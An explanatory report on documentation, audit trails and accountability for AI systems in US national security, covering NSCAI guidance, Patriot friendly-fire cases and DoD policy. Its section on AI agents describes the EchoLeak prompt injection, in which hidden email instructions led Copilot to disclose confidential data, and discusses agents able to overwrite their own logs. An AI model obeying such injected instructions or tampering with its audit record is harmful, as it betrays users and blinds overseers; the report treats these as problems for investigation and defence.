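# Documentation, audit trails and accountability for AI systems in US national security

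## What did the Commission want agencies to record about an AI system?

Documentation and audit trails are records that let people outside a project establish how its engineers built an AI system, what the system did in use, and who was operating it. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI, or the Commission), an advisory body that Congress created in 2018, made a detailed early proposal for such records in US national security. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the Commission, whose fifteen members came from technology companies, research institutions and government. According to its *Final Report*, delivered in March 2021, its task was to advise the President and Congress on developing AI for the country's security and defence needs. Its recommendations were not binding on agencies.

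Chapter 7 of that report covers when an agency may rely on an AI system. The published summary, NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, takes its central term from an international standard on software assurance, ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-1. The standard defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" and adds that those grounds must be stronger when people depend more heavily on a system. Justified confidence is therefore trust based on evidence, and higher stakes require more evidence. A program that flags possible targets needs far more than one that sorts routine email. The Commission set no fixed threshold and left officials to decide, case by case, how much confidence is enough. They can hardly do so without knowing what data the system was trained on, how it was tested and how it has behaved since.

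The practical instructions are in a companion list, the Key Considerations, which the Commission first issued in July 2020. The abridged text of that month, NSCAI's *Key Considerations for Responsible Development & Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), lists the intended users as, at a minimum, the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the FBI, and the departments of Homeland Security, Energy, State, and Health and Human Services. An abridged version became an appendix to the Final Report. The fullest account is Horvitz, Young and colleagues (2021), *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence*, published in April 2021. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft scientist who had led the Commission's work on ethics, wrote it with Jessica Young, Rama Elluru and Chuck Howell. They describe the practices as a minimum.

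Documentation is the account people write of a system's data, model, tests, intended uses, dependencies and maintenance needs, much of it before the system goes into service. Traceability is broader, and includes logging and monitoring as well as documentation. It means recording enough about how an organisation built and used a system for the relevant people to understand it and reconstruct events. A system is auditable if a reviewer can examine it at every stage of its life and determine whether it complies with policy, standards or regulations. Horvitz and colleagues use "audit trail" without defining it. In ordinary engineering usage it means the time-ordered logs that software writes continuously once a system is in service. A reviewer can use them to establish what the system and its users did.

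### The written record

The documentation list begins with data. If a system uses machine learning, meaning that it derives its rules from examples, the agency should record which data trained and tested it, how annotators labelled the data, and why, how and from whom the data were collected. It should also record the data's intended uses and any caveats about reusing them. The paper's industry example is the datasheet for datasets, a standard set of questions for a dataset's makers to answer, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018. The caveats guard against what the Commission, by analogy with medicines, called "off-label" use, meaning the use of data or a model suited to one purpose for a different one.

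The recommended documentation also covers the algorithm that produced the model, the model's characteristics, including how its developers trained it, and its intended uses, alone or as part of a larger system. In its summary of Chapter 7, the Commission suggests that agencies explore a stricter version of the intended-use record, a label giving the narrow task or mission for which engineers designed and tested the system. Horvitz and colleagues also want a record of settings that look technical but trade one harm against another. Examples are a threshold, which catches more true cases but causes more false alarms when lowered, and the weights that a self-driving vehicle gives to speed and to safety. The argument for recording these choices is that a deliberate choice is easier to review than one an engineer made in passing.

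The third item is the connections and dependencies between systems. In the paper's military example, a program that tracks and classifies objects feeds one that ranks targets, which feeds one that matches weapons to those targets. An error in the first program affects the later ones. An improvement to the first may also cause errors in the later ones, because they were tuned to its old behaviour.

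The Commission wanted agencies to record their test methods, performance measures and results. The paper mentions the confusion matrix, a table that counts correct and incorrect outputs of each type, and the thresholds in force during the test. The record should also state whether the test data were real or simulated, and what the testers assumed. The Commission was building on an established practice. Since 2008 the Defense Department has had a standard, MIL-STD-3022, for documenting whether a model or simulation meets its specification (verification), whether it matches the world well enough for its purpose (validation), and whether an official has accepted it for that purpose (accreditation).

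The last item is maintenance. Agencies should document when they must re-test, retrain or tune the system, particularly when it moves to a different setting or keeps learning in use. They should also document maintenance requirements for datasets, since a system's performance can decline as real-world conditions diverge from the data.

The Commission wanted a common documentation strategy for all national security agencies and asked them to run pilots in the meantime. Later civilian guidance is much the same. *AI System Documentation* (2024), published by the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency (NTIA), cites a framework from Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office. The framework covers data provenance, test metrics, design choices and updates. It also includes change logs, which the Commission's list does not mention by name. Change logs are useful because a description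 of an older version may mislead users of the current one.

### What the logs hold

The 2021 paper applies traceability to four things. The table gives the details of each log, which the paper puts in footnotes.

| What the agency traces | What the log holds | What a reviewer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Development and testing | Steps in defining the problem and purpose, and in design, training and development | Find out how a flaw entered the system |
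| Operation | Steps the system took while in use | Analyse an accident afterwards |
| Users and their behaviour | Who had access and how operators used the system, with cryptographic controls so that nobody can later deny an action | Check human oversight |
| Auditing | System health; each recommendation, classification or action, with its input and the internal states that mattered; sign-offs for particular rules | Explain single decisions and follow performance over months |

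The operation log and the auditing log overlap, and an engineer would probably build them together. The hard part is recording why the system acted as it did. Software can store the internal numbers behind a modern neural network's output, but storing them doesn't by itself explain the output, and Horvitz and colleagues call for research into how well interpretability tools work. They also want audits to check that test results hold up on real workloads, and they want systems to support forensic analysis when a criminal investigation requires it.

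### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, an agency deploys a program that detects vehicles in aerial images. In tests, it raised an alert on 95% of the images that showed a vehicle (its true positive rate) and on 5% of those that did not (its false positive rate). Half of the test images showed vehicles. At that proportion, 10,000 images would produce 4,750 correct alerts and 250 false ones, so 95% of the alerts would be correct.

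In the field, over mostly empty country, 1% of images show a vehicle. Ten thousand images now include 100 with vehicles, of which the detector finds 95. It also raises an alert on 5% of the other 9,900, which makes 495 false alerts. Of 590 alerts in all, about 16% are right. If *p* is the share of images with a vehicle, the general formula is:

share of alerts that are right = 0.95*p* / (0.95*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*))

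The detector and its two rates have not changed, so an operator who had seen only those rates would have had no warning. An operator could get that warning from the test record, provided it describes the test data as the Commission asked. A line recording that half the test images showed vehicles is enough for anyone to redo the sum. Horvitz and colleagues separately ask agencies to document how well the data represent the context at hand, which should prompt the same calculation before the move to a new region. A busy operator may not read any of this, and there the paper relies on training in false positives, precision and similar measures.

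Suppose one false alert sends a patrol to an empty field. An investigator would start with the operation log, which should give the time, the image's identifier, the model version, the detector's score and the threshold in use at the time. If the agency kept the image, the investigator can run the same model version on it again, and a different score would point to an altered model or a damaged file. The user log shows who opened the alert and how long they took to pass it on. A gap of two seconds would suggest that they confirmed the machine's result without scrutiny, a habit the paper warns about. The development log may show that the training images contained nothing like the farm sheds that triggered the alert. Several weeks of auditing logs would show that false alerts are common in that region, where they make up 84% of the total.

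### Cost, storage and secrecy

Horvitz and colleagues concede that this infrastructure will take significant work and make AI systems more expensive to build. They call it "a necessary investment" given the government's commitment to accountability, discoverability and legal compliance. The paper doesn't estimate the cost, so a programme manager could not use it to judge how much logging is justified for a modest system.

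They reply that designers must weigh the value of the data against the expense of storage and bandwidth, as designers of flight recorders do. The invented detector processes 10,000 images an hour at 5 MB each, so saving every image would take 1.2 TB a day. Saving only a 2 KB log entry for each image would take about 0.5 GB a day, some 2,500 times less, but an investigator could then see only what the detector reported, not what it was looking at. Keeping only the images that set off alerts would take about 71 GB a day. But the detector also misses five vehicles an hour, and the images that show them would be lost. Keeping a random sample of the unflagged images would recover a few.

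Agencies can also vary how long they keep records. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) suggest storing complete logs for a default period, extending it if an investigation begins, and keeping logs longer where incidents are more likely or more serious. Thirty days of the detector's images would take up 36 TB. Documents are far smaller, and NTIA favours keeping them throughout development and deployment and for some years afterwards. One commenter it cites proposed three years, and another proposed seven.

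Secrecy is the harder objection, because an interface that shows an auditor the detector's scores would also show an intruder which netting or paint pushes a vehicle below the threshold. Horvitz and colleagues tell agencies to consider carefully how they expose audit trail interfaces, and NSCAI adds that monitoring tools need protection against espionage and tampering, but neither specifies how to design such safeguards. The paper also recommends that agencies publish documentation where feasible, which for an intelligence system may mean publishing very little.

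### Standards for audit trails

The Commission wrote that recommended practices for audit trails existed but that "standards have yet to be developed". It contrasted this with IEC 61508, a safety standard that many industries, including nuclear power, require. Without such standards for audit trails, the Commission found, agencies had trouble seeing into their own systems, and vendors were asking for clear requirements on what to build in.

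Work since then has dealt with testing and audit trails separately. NIST, the federal standards agency, has outlined a "zero draft" of a standard on AI testing, which it plans to pass to international standards bodies. The outline describes a general framework without technical detail and does not cover logs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reports that NIST's cybersecurity centre lists the integrity of audit trails as a gap and wants logs that AI agents cannot tamper with. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes auditability among its principles for agents, with advice on what to log, but a contracting officer could not cite this guidance as a technical specification. So at least part of the gap the Commission described remained in 2026.

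### When the agency did not train the model

Under the July 2020 text, the same standards apply to systems an agency acquires and those it builds, and the office running a tender should ask bidders for goals in line with the Key Considerations. An agency that buys a model can document its own tests, connections and maintenance. Compliance is difficult to check for the training data and the making of the model, because the agency depends on what the developer discloses.

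Evidence on such disclosure comes from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on the repository Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a model card, the usual summary of a model's abilities and limits, and 75.2% had fields specific to safety. But many safety sections contained only general disclaimers and did not describe how the model had been tested. A model's popularity did not predict how much its card contained. The study relied partly on keyword counts, which measure whether a card mentions a subject but not whether the statement is true, so actual disclosure may be worse than the percentages suggest.

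The omission most relevant to the Commission's list is a model's origins. Developers often train one model on the outputs of another, and Chae and colleagues found that they rarely disclose this in any standard way, so a buyer cannot tell whether a model's refusals or faults came from an earlier one. Developers also scatter documentation across papers, web pages and blog posts and often fail to update it when the model changes, according to *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025). Outdated documentation matters more to a buyer that replaces models quickly, as the Defense Department's 30-day target for new models would require. The buyer's best protection is probably to record the exact version it received and repeat its own tests on each new one.

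### When the system is an agent

The vehicle detector gives one output for one input. An agent, as *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) defines it, instead pursues a goal autonomously, uses tools such as web browsers, and runs in a loop in which it chooses each next step. According to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), a run can take anywhere from a handful of calls to thousands of steps, sometimes with sub-agents. A log of only the final result would leave out nearly everything of interest. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) therefore recommends describing an incident as a whole trajectory, in part because the text that misled an agent may disappear before an investigator arrives.

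According to Ezell and colleagues, an investigator would need activity logs that hold the prompts, any outside material the agent read, its written reasoning, and its actions. The investigator would also need system documentation that includes the exact version and a change log, and information about what each tool allowed the agent to do, what it returned, and any errors.

Their test case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported and Microsoft then fixed. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot disclose confidential data without the user doing anything. Public accounts show that the filters failed, but not whether the model mistook the hidden commands for a genuine request or identified them as malicious and complied anyway. The two faults might need different repairs. To find out which occurred, an investigator would want the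 email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning. The reasoning would be imperfect evidence, since what a model writes does not always match how it reached its output.

Some of these records may never exist. OpenAI and Anthropic offer approved customers terms under which the company stores no data by default, and Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may then be impossible. An agency that wants such terms for secrecy would have to keep the logs itself.

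If one agent delegates a task to another, such as deleting a file, the second agent's log alone will not show where the order came from. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) proposes that each such request leave an entry with the caller's identity, the task, the authorisation, the time and the outcome, plus an identifier that links it to the task that prompted it. The Singapore guidance makes the operator of the coordinating software responsible for keeping these trails coherent across organisations. No log format can determine which official is accountable for the deletion.

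An agent may also be able to alter its own record. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) finds that most agents write to a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite. It proposes storage that accepts new entries but no changes, with controls on who may read them. *Authorization Architectures* adds hash chains, in which each entry contains a digest of the previous one, so an edited entry no longer matches the digest that follows it. In its design, the entries that link an action to the information behind it take the most resources to record and search. In a case like EchoLeak, an investigator would use those links to trace the leaked data back to the email.

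## Who answers when an AI system fails?

Good logs let an investigator find out what a system did and who was using it. Accountability also requires that the agency has named a person who must explain the result, and that a superior, court or legislature has the power to act on the explanation. The last part of the Key Considerations lists five accountability practices.

### The five practices

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) wanted every national security agency, and each branch of the armed forces, to put a full-time official for responsible AI on its senior leadership team. This official would oversee training, advise on policy and purchasing, and decide how the agency governs its AI. In 2021 NSCAI found such an official only at the Defense Department. Elsewhere, employees usually did the work voluntarily and part-time. *Pentagon AI oversight office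 struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Pentagon office given this task in 2022 had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026.

Agencies should also record who is accountable for developing or buying, authorising, operating and maintaining each system or any part of it, and for enforcing the rules for its use. They should write down how they would hold these people to account and who is entitled to know about that procedure.

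Agencies should also record, with dates, the chain of custody (who held the system at each stage) and the chain of command (who gave orders about it). If a contractor retrains a model in March and a new unit takes it over in April, either could be at fault for a failure in May, and the investigator needs to know what each received.

Agency staff should also be able to raise concerns, for example with an ombudsman. People harmed by a system should have a grievance process, and people found at fault should be able to appeal. Horvitz and colleagues would allow appeals against a system's inferences and recommendations as well as its decisions. That could help someone who loses a security clearance, but a person on a target list cannot appeal an inference they will never learn about.

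The last practice is support for outside oversight, chiefly by Congress, through records that people outside the agency can use.

### The soldier's weapon

Horvitz and colleagues describe a case in which a soldier uses an AI-enabled weapon and the result violates the law of war. They write that a military tribunal should be able to re-create what happened from audit trails and other documentation. They expect accountability to be "elusive if not impossible" unless policies require technology for keeping such records and those policies are enforced.

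Suppose a weapon's software marks a farm truck at dusk as an armoured vehicle, and a soldier fires, killing four civilians. The law of war judges attackers on the information reasonably available to them at the time, a principle known as the Rendulic rule after a German general tried at Nuremberg. An honest and reasonable mistake is therefore not usually a crime. What the screen showed before the soldier fired matters as much as what was on the road, and the investigator has to ask why the screen showed it.

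| Person | What the investigator must establish | Records that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Whether the team knew, or should have known, that the software confuses trucks with armoured vehicles, and whether it told the buyer | Training data, known limits, contract specifications, written warnings |
| Tester | Whether the tests covered dusk and civilian traffic, and whether the report disclosed the errors | Test plan, description of the test data, results |
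| Authorising official | Whether the official saw those results, and what conditions the approval carried | Signed approval, conditions, any waiver |
| Commander | Whether the orders respected the conditions, and what the commander knew of earlier errors | Orders, rules of engagement, earlier incident reports |
| Operator | What the display showed, how long the soldier had to decide, and what the training taught | Operation log, user log, training record |

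Suppose next that the test report showed a high error rate at dusk and that the authorising official approved the weapon for daylight only. If the commander received that condition and ordered a dusk patrol to use the weapon anyway, the commander is most responsible. If the approving office never sent the condition to the unit, the office is probably at fault. The weapon's log would be identical in both cases, so the investigator could tell them apart only from a dated record of who received the condition.

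Written warnings may also help protect the developer from liability. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court shielded military contractors from liability for design defects if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor had disclosed any dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

### Can anyone fairly be blamed?

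Even when records are complete, there may be nobody to blame for a failure. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for harm done by a learning machine whose behaviour neither its makers nor its users could predict. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons that choose their own targets. Sparrow argues that the programmers may have warned that the weapon could attack the wrong people, and that they do not control what it learns later. The commander who sends it out does not control whom it attacks. Blaming the machine is pointless because it cannot suffer punishment. Sparrow argues that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and concludes that using such weapons is unethical.

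Better logs do not refute this argument. If they prove that the weapon misread the truck because of something it learned after deployment, which nobody could have foreseen, then nobody can be blamed. Documentation helps more before a failure, because a written warning makes the failure foreseeable. An official who approves a weapon after reading that it keeps learning in the field knowingly accepts a risk.

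In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warns that when an automated system fails, its human operator gets the blame despite having had little control, while the technology's reputation survives. She compares the operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 partly fits this pattern. An Uber test car's sensors detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the car hit her, but its software never classified her as a pedestrian. Federal investigators criticised both the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, and the company's safety culture. The car's data were detailed enough to reconstruct the software's errors, but prosecutors charged only the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

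Audit trails could even make this worse, because the best evidence will often concern the most junior person involved. A user log records the time of every click an operator makes, while the meeting where the weapon was chosen may leave only a page of minutes. Horvitz and colleagues recognize part of the problem and tell designers to avoid "unjustified reliance on humans in the loop as failsafe mechanisms".

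Military law offers a reply to Sparrow. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are liable for their subordinates' war crimes if they knew or should have known of them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Human Rights Watch objected in *Mind the Gap* (2015) that a machine cannot commit a crime, so there is no crime for the commander to prevent or punish. The Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* avoids this difficulty by placing the duties to spare civilians on the people who use a weapon, not on the weapon itself. Under this approach, a commander who sends an unpredictable weapon into a crowded street has personally broken the law, whatever targets the software selects.

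That answer seems sufficient for the soldier's weapon, which a person aims and fires. It does not cover a commander who reasonably relies on a well-tested weapon that then fails in a way nobody foresaw. Nobody is guilty in that case, but the same is true when a conventional missile has a hidden fault. People who accept that wars include blameless accidents will see no special gap in responsibility here, while Sparrow's view of just war rules out accepting such accidents from weapons that choose their targets.

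Later writers have tried to fill the gap by agreement or by law. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in 2015 that a senior person accept responsibility in advance, as a condition of deploying the weapon. The Commission's idea of a documented accountable person is similar, although the Key Considerations do not ask anyone to take the blame for unforeseeable failures. In *War Torts* (2016), Rebecca Crootof proposed making states pay for serious harm without proof of fault. Her scheme would depend much less on records, since a claimant would have to show what the weapon did but not who should have foreseen it.

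### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot missile-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. The Patriot used rule-based automation, not machine learning. Its computer compared each object on the radar with criteria that people had programmed, so its behaviour was in principle predictable. If records and command responsibility are enough to produce accountability, they should have done so here.

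On the night of 22 March a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The aircraft's descent matched the Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The aircraft did not reply to the battery's electronic challenge, which should prompt a friendly aircraft to identify itself. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the crew complied with their rules of engagement for self-defence.

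The British board of inquiry listed eight contributory factors, most of them decisions by people far from the battery. The system's programmed criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and the board thought they should have matched the known Iraqi threat much more closely. The Army trained crews to react quickly and trust the system but gave them little practice in spotting false alarms. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew lacked a wider picture of the airspace. The crew also lacked the codes for a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. The published summary does not name any of the officials who made these decisions.

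US Central Command, which ran the war, emphasised the aircraft's faulty transponder. It found no negligence by the crew, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), and nobody faced charges or discipline.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) recounts that two batteries and a command centre each mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, and each report made the others more confident. Central Command took more than 20 months to release a summary, which does not explain the misidentification. A news report of the time, *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, adds that the investigators found violations of standard launch procedures but gave no details. Central Command again disciplined nobody. The pilot's father, an Air Force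 veteran, said he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

The British board had the Tornado's data recorder, the wreckage and witness statements from both countries, and could establish the aircraft's altitude and which codes the battery lacked. It could not prove why the transponder was silent, but the most likely explanation was a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not display. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, reviewed the friendly-fire incidents and found "insufficient data to pin down the exact causes of failure" in many instances. Its full report is classified.

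The board was clearer about the design and recommended giving operators more control. Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles in a month when coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile. At that ratio, even a system that very rarely misclassifies aircraft can kill friendly crews, for the same reason that the hypothetical vehicle detector gave mostly false alerts over empty country.

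Neither theory fits these shootings well. People had written every rule the computer followed, so Sparrow's gap did not arise, and the investigators did not make the crews a crumple zone. The shootings are closer to what the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the problem of "many hands", in which so many people contribute to an outcome that no one seems to answer for it. If the documentation had named an owner for the classification criteria, that owner would at least have had to explain why the criteria were so broad. Still, there can be accountability without punishment. Britain changed its transponder checks and cockpit warnings, which may have done more to protect later crews than a court martial would have.

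Commanders do sometimes answer personally. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on two US Navy jets and hit one. According to Task & Purpose, a military news site, investigators called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" and found that action at multiple levels could have prevented the incident. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the Navy relieved the captain in January 2025 but would not say what other action it had taken. The public therefore knows of consequences only for the captain.

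### Who can check from outside?

Horvitz and colleagues warn that internal self-assessment alone may prove inadequate. They give little argument for this, but the Patriot case offers some support, because insiders knew about a fault and did not fix it. The Defense Science Board noted that the military's encrypted identification system had performed badly in many training exercises before the war, and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

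Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies, are generally entitled to see their agency's records, including classified ones. But the Secretary of Defense can stop an inspector general's audit or investigation that touches on operational plans, intelligence or other sensitive matters if he judges it necessary for national security. The inspector general must then tell Congress within 30 days. Presidents can also remove inspectors general, and in January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Defense Department's inspector general and more than a dozen others.

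Congress's armed services and intelligence committees receive classified briefings, but for the most closely held defence programmes the Secretary of Defense can waive the usual reports and inform only the senior members of the relevant committees. A handful of legislators, often without expert staff present, could hardly check a model's test results. Horvitz and colleagues conceded in 2021 that no external oversight mechanism existed specifically for AI in national security, and did not settle how to supplement the inspectors general.

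Outsiders may learn little about AI's role in a failure, as a recent case suggests. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, missiles struck a school in Minab and killed at least 123 children. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from an openly partisan newsletter, relays a Bloomberg investigation into an unreleased Defense Department review. Despite the headline, the review reportedly lists overreliance on AI as one of several causes, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staffing cuts. The US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility when The Yeshiva World published *Targeting Overhaul* (2026). In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former officials say that AI systems in the war largely worked as programmed and that the people using them may have been unable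 to keep up. Without the review and its evidence, outsiders cannot test either account.

### Proposals for independent scrutiny

Before it finished its work, the Commission heard a case for more openness from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The institute's *Making Responsible AI the Norm rather than the Exception* (2021) drew on a public workshop about the July 2020 text, which the institute strongly endorsed. The institute asked each agency to identify the individuals in charge, partly so that outsiders could judge progress. Workshop participants repeatedly pointed out that there was no plan to share the documentation with the public. The institute recommended publishing it by default, except where national security requires secrecy, and making public the system for classifying audit reports. Agencies would then have to justify withholding documents. For a weapon, though, the national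 security exception would probably cover most of what an auditor needs.

More recent proposals would give selected outsiders access to confidential material. In 2025 Aidan Homewood and colleagues proposed that independent reviewers check whether AI companies follow their own safety frameworks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) goes further and proposes that auditors examine a company's models, training processes, governance records and staff. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on site under strict non-disclosure terms. Company boards, and in some cases regulators, would get the full report, and the public would get a summary or redacted version. Auditors would disclose financial ties and observe cooling-off periods between audit and industry jobs. Their findings would lapse when the system changed enough to undermine them.

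Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance. They recommend the lowest level for advanced AI generally. It matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. An auditor working at the highest level could rule out significant deception. The top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, so an agency could not simply order an audit at either level for a secret weapon today.

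Both proposals concern companies, whose secrets are mostly commercial. Auditors of a classified system would also need security clearances, which the government under audit could refuse or withdraw. However, Brundage and colleagues urge governments to write audit requirements into procurement, with especially strong requirements for defence. In the soldier's case, such an audit could show what the developer knew about how the system handled trucks at dusk, but it would not cover the commander's orders.

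## How far has the Defense Department adopted these practices?

The Defense Department committed itself to traceable AI in February 2020, five months before the Commission published its first Key Considerations. That month, Secretary of Defense Mark Esper adopted a revised set of the ethical principles for military AI that the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory group that Eric Schmidt also chaired, had proposed in October 2019. Under these principles, the department's AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Responsible" means that personnel use judgement and care and remain responsible for how they develop and use AI. "Traceable" means that the relevant personnel understand the technology, with "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation".

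The Commission therefore adopted an existing commitment to auditable documentation. It added detail, such as what each log should hold, and tried to extend the practices to agencies outside the department. Esper's principles do not specify any document or log that a project must produce, so an auditor would struggle to prove that a project had violated them.

### From principles to a plan

In May 2021, two months after the Final Report, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks issued a memo on putting the principles into practice. It has six "tenets", covering governance, users' trust in the systems, acquisition, requirements, cooperation with partners, and the workforce. The memo gave much of the work to a Responsible AI Working Council. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, the council was to write a plan with metrics and timelines, identify the skills staff needed, and recommend changes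 to purchasing.

The memo has limited authority. Alissa Czyz, who directed a later Government Accountability Office (GAO) review, calls it "not a department instruction" in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). She says the department has signalled that its staff should implement the tenets.

The Department of Defense published the plan, the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, in June 2022. It required all the department's components (the armed services, commands and defence agencies) to keep their AI in line with the principles, and divided the work into 64 tasks, each with a lead office. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, reports that one of the first tasks finished was naming a responsible AI lead in each component. This partly meets the Commission's request for a responsible official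 in every agency and service, though a lead need not sit on the senior leadership team.

The components carry out the plan, while the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) issues guidance and oversees progress. CDAO's position was unsettled for years. In November 2024 the DoD Inspector General reported that the directive defining the office's role had still been a draft that June, which left its responsibilities unclear to the rest of the department. The department has since issued the directive. In August 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg placed CDAO under the research and engineering chief. The office had previously reported directly to the Deputy Secretary. Feinberg said the move was meant to speed up adoption, but it also put responsible AI one level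 further from the department's top leadership.

### The directive on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 has more force than the memo or the Pathway because it is formal department policy that every component must follow. It covers weapons that can select and engage targets without further human action. The January 2023 revision requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The people who authorise, direct or operate such weapons must take appropriate care and obey the law of war. Any AI in the weapons must conform to the 2020 principles, and the relevant personnel must be able to audit and explain its technology and data sources.

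Senior officials check compliance before a weapon enters formal development and again before it is fielded. The policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the research chief for the first and the acquisition chief for the second. These reviews should give an investigator the names of the people who approved the weapon and the evidence they relied on, much as the Commission wanted. But the directive does not list what the weapon's operation log must contain, so a programme could satisfy the reviewers with good test results and still field a weapon that records little.

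Supervised systems that defend occupied bases against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from senior review. This exemption probably covers a Patriot battery like the one that shot down the Tornado in 2003. The Deputy Secretary can also waive the senior review, but not the legal review, if there is an urgent military need.

NSPM-11, President Trump's memorandum on AI in national security, required another revision of the directive by about 3 September 2026. It is unclear whether the department met that date, so these requirements may have changed. The scope of the rules is also disputed. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the definitions need an update because nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. A project office that classifies its weapon as semi-autonomous avoids the senior review, so the definition partly determines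 which approvals leave a record.

### The Toolkit's questions

In November 2023, CDAO released a voluntary Responsible AI Toolkit to help project teams apply the principles. One stage of its main assessment is called "Log for Traceability", and a separate questionnaire on responsibility flows covers who will do what. Several of its questions closely match the Commission's practices.

| What the Toolkit asks, in brief | The Commission's practice | How the answer could help after a failure |
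|---|---|---|
| Who tracks and certifies changes during development, and can that person order corrections? | Record who is accountable for development | Identifies who accepted a faulty change |
| Who has access to the models, and who manages permissions? | Log users and their access | Narrows down who could have altered the system |
| Who decides when to retrain a model or move to a new version? | Document maintenance needs | Identifies who left an outdated model in service |
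| How do people flag concerns or incidents, and who sorts them? | Give staff a way to raise concerns | Shows whether anyone received a warning |
| Who will carry out government or third-party audits? | Support outside oversight | Leads to earlier findings |
| Do accountability flows exist for commanders and operators? | Record the chain of command | Helps only if the team wrote down the names |

A team could answer yes to the last question and still leave an investigator with nothing useful. For the question about changes during development, a team can name a role instead of a person. That is practical in an organisation where people change posts often, but after a failure the investigator would need a dated roster to identify who held the role. The Toolkit helps a conscientious team remember these things, but it gives nobody the power to stop a project whose team has left the form blank.

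### The January 2026 strategy

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, set out its current strategy in a six-page memorandum. Secretary Pete Hegseth signed it on 9 January as an order to the department's leaders. He wants the newest AI models in service within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying models. He also directs the research chief to set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. He lists testing, certification and authorisations to operate among the areas where officials must remove "blockers".

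The 30 days have to cover delivery, security approval, testing and any documentation the department still wants. If a department had four suppliers and each released a model every three months, staff would deploy 16 models a year, or about one every 23 days. They could keep up with the documentation only if software produced most of it.

Hegseth redefines "Responsible AI" in the same memorandum. He wants models without "ideological 'tuning'" and without supplier policies that limit lawful military uses. Contracts for AI services were to include standard "any lawful use" terms within 180 days, by early July. He also told CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memorandum, so the Pathway and the Toolkit could be revised. The unclassified text does not mention the 2020 principles or audit trails.

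Hegseth requires programme managers to publish enough about a system's interfaces for another company to connect to it without the main contractor's help, and components to keep catalogues of their data and system interfaces. These requirements overlap with the Commission's request for a record of the connections between systems, but their purpose is competition and reuse. An interface document can describe what format a targeting program accepts, but an investigator couldn't learn from it which version was running on the night of an accident.

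The strategy also promises "single accountable leaders" for seven priority projects, one of which is to develop AI agents for tasks up to and including "kill chain execution". These leaders must demonstrate progress every month, and CDAO is to measure how fast they deploy. These requirements make the leaders accountable for delay but do not establish who is accountable if an agent picks the wrong target.

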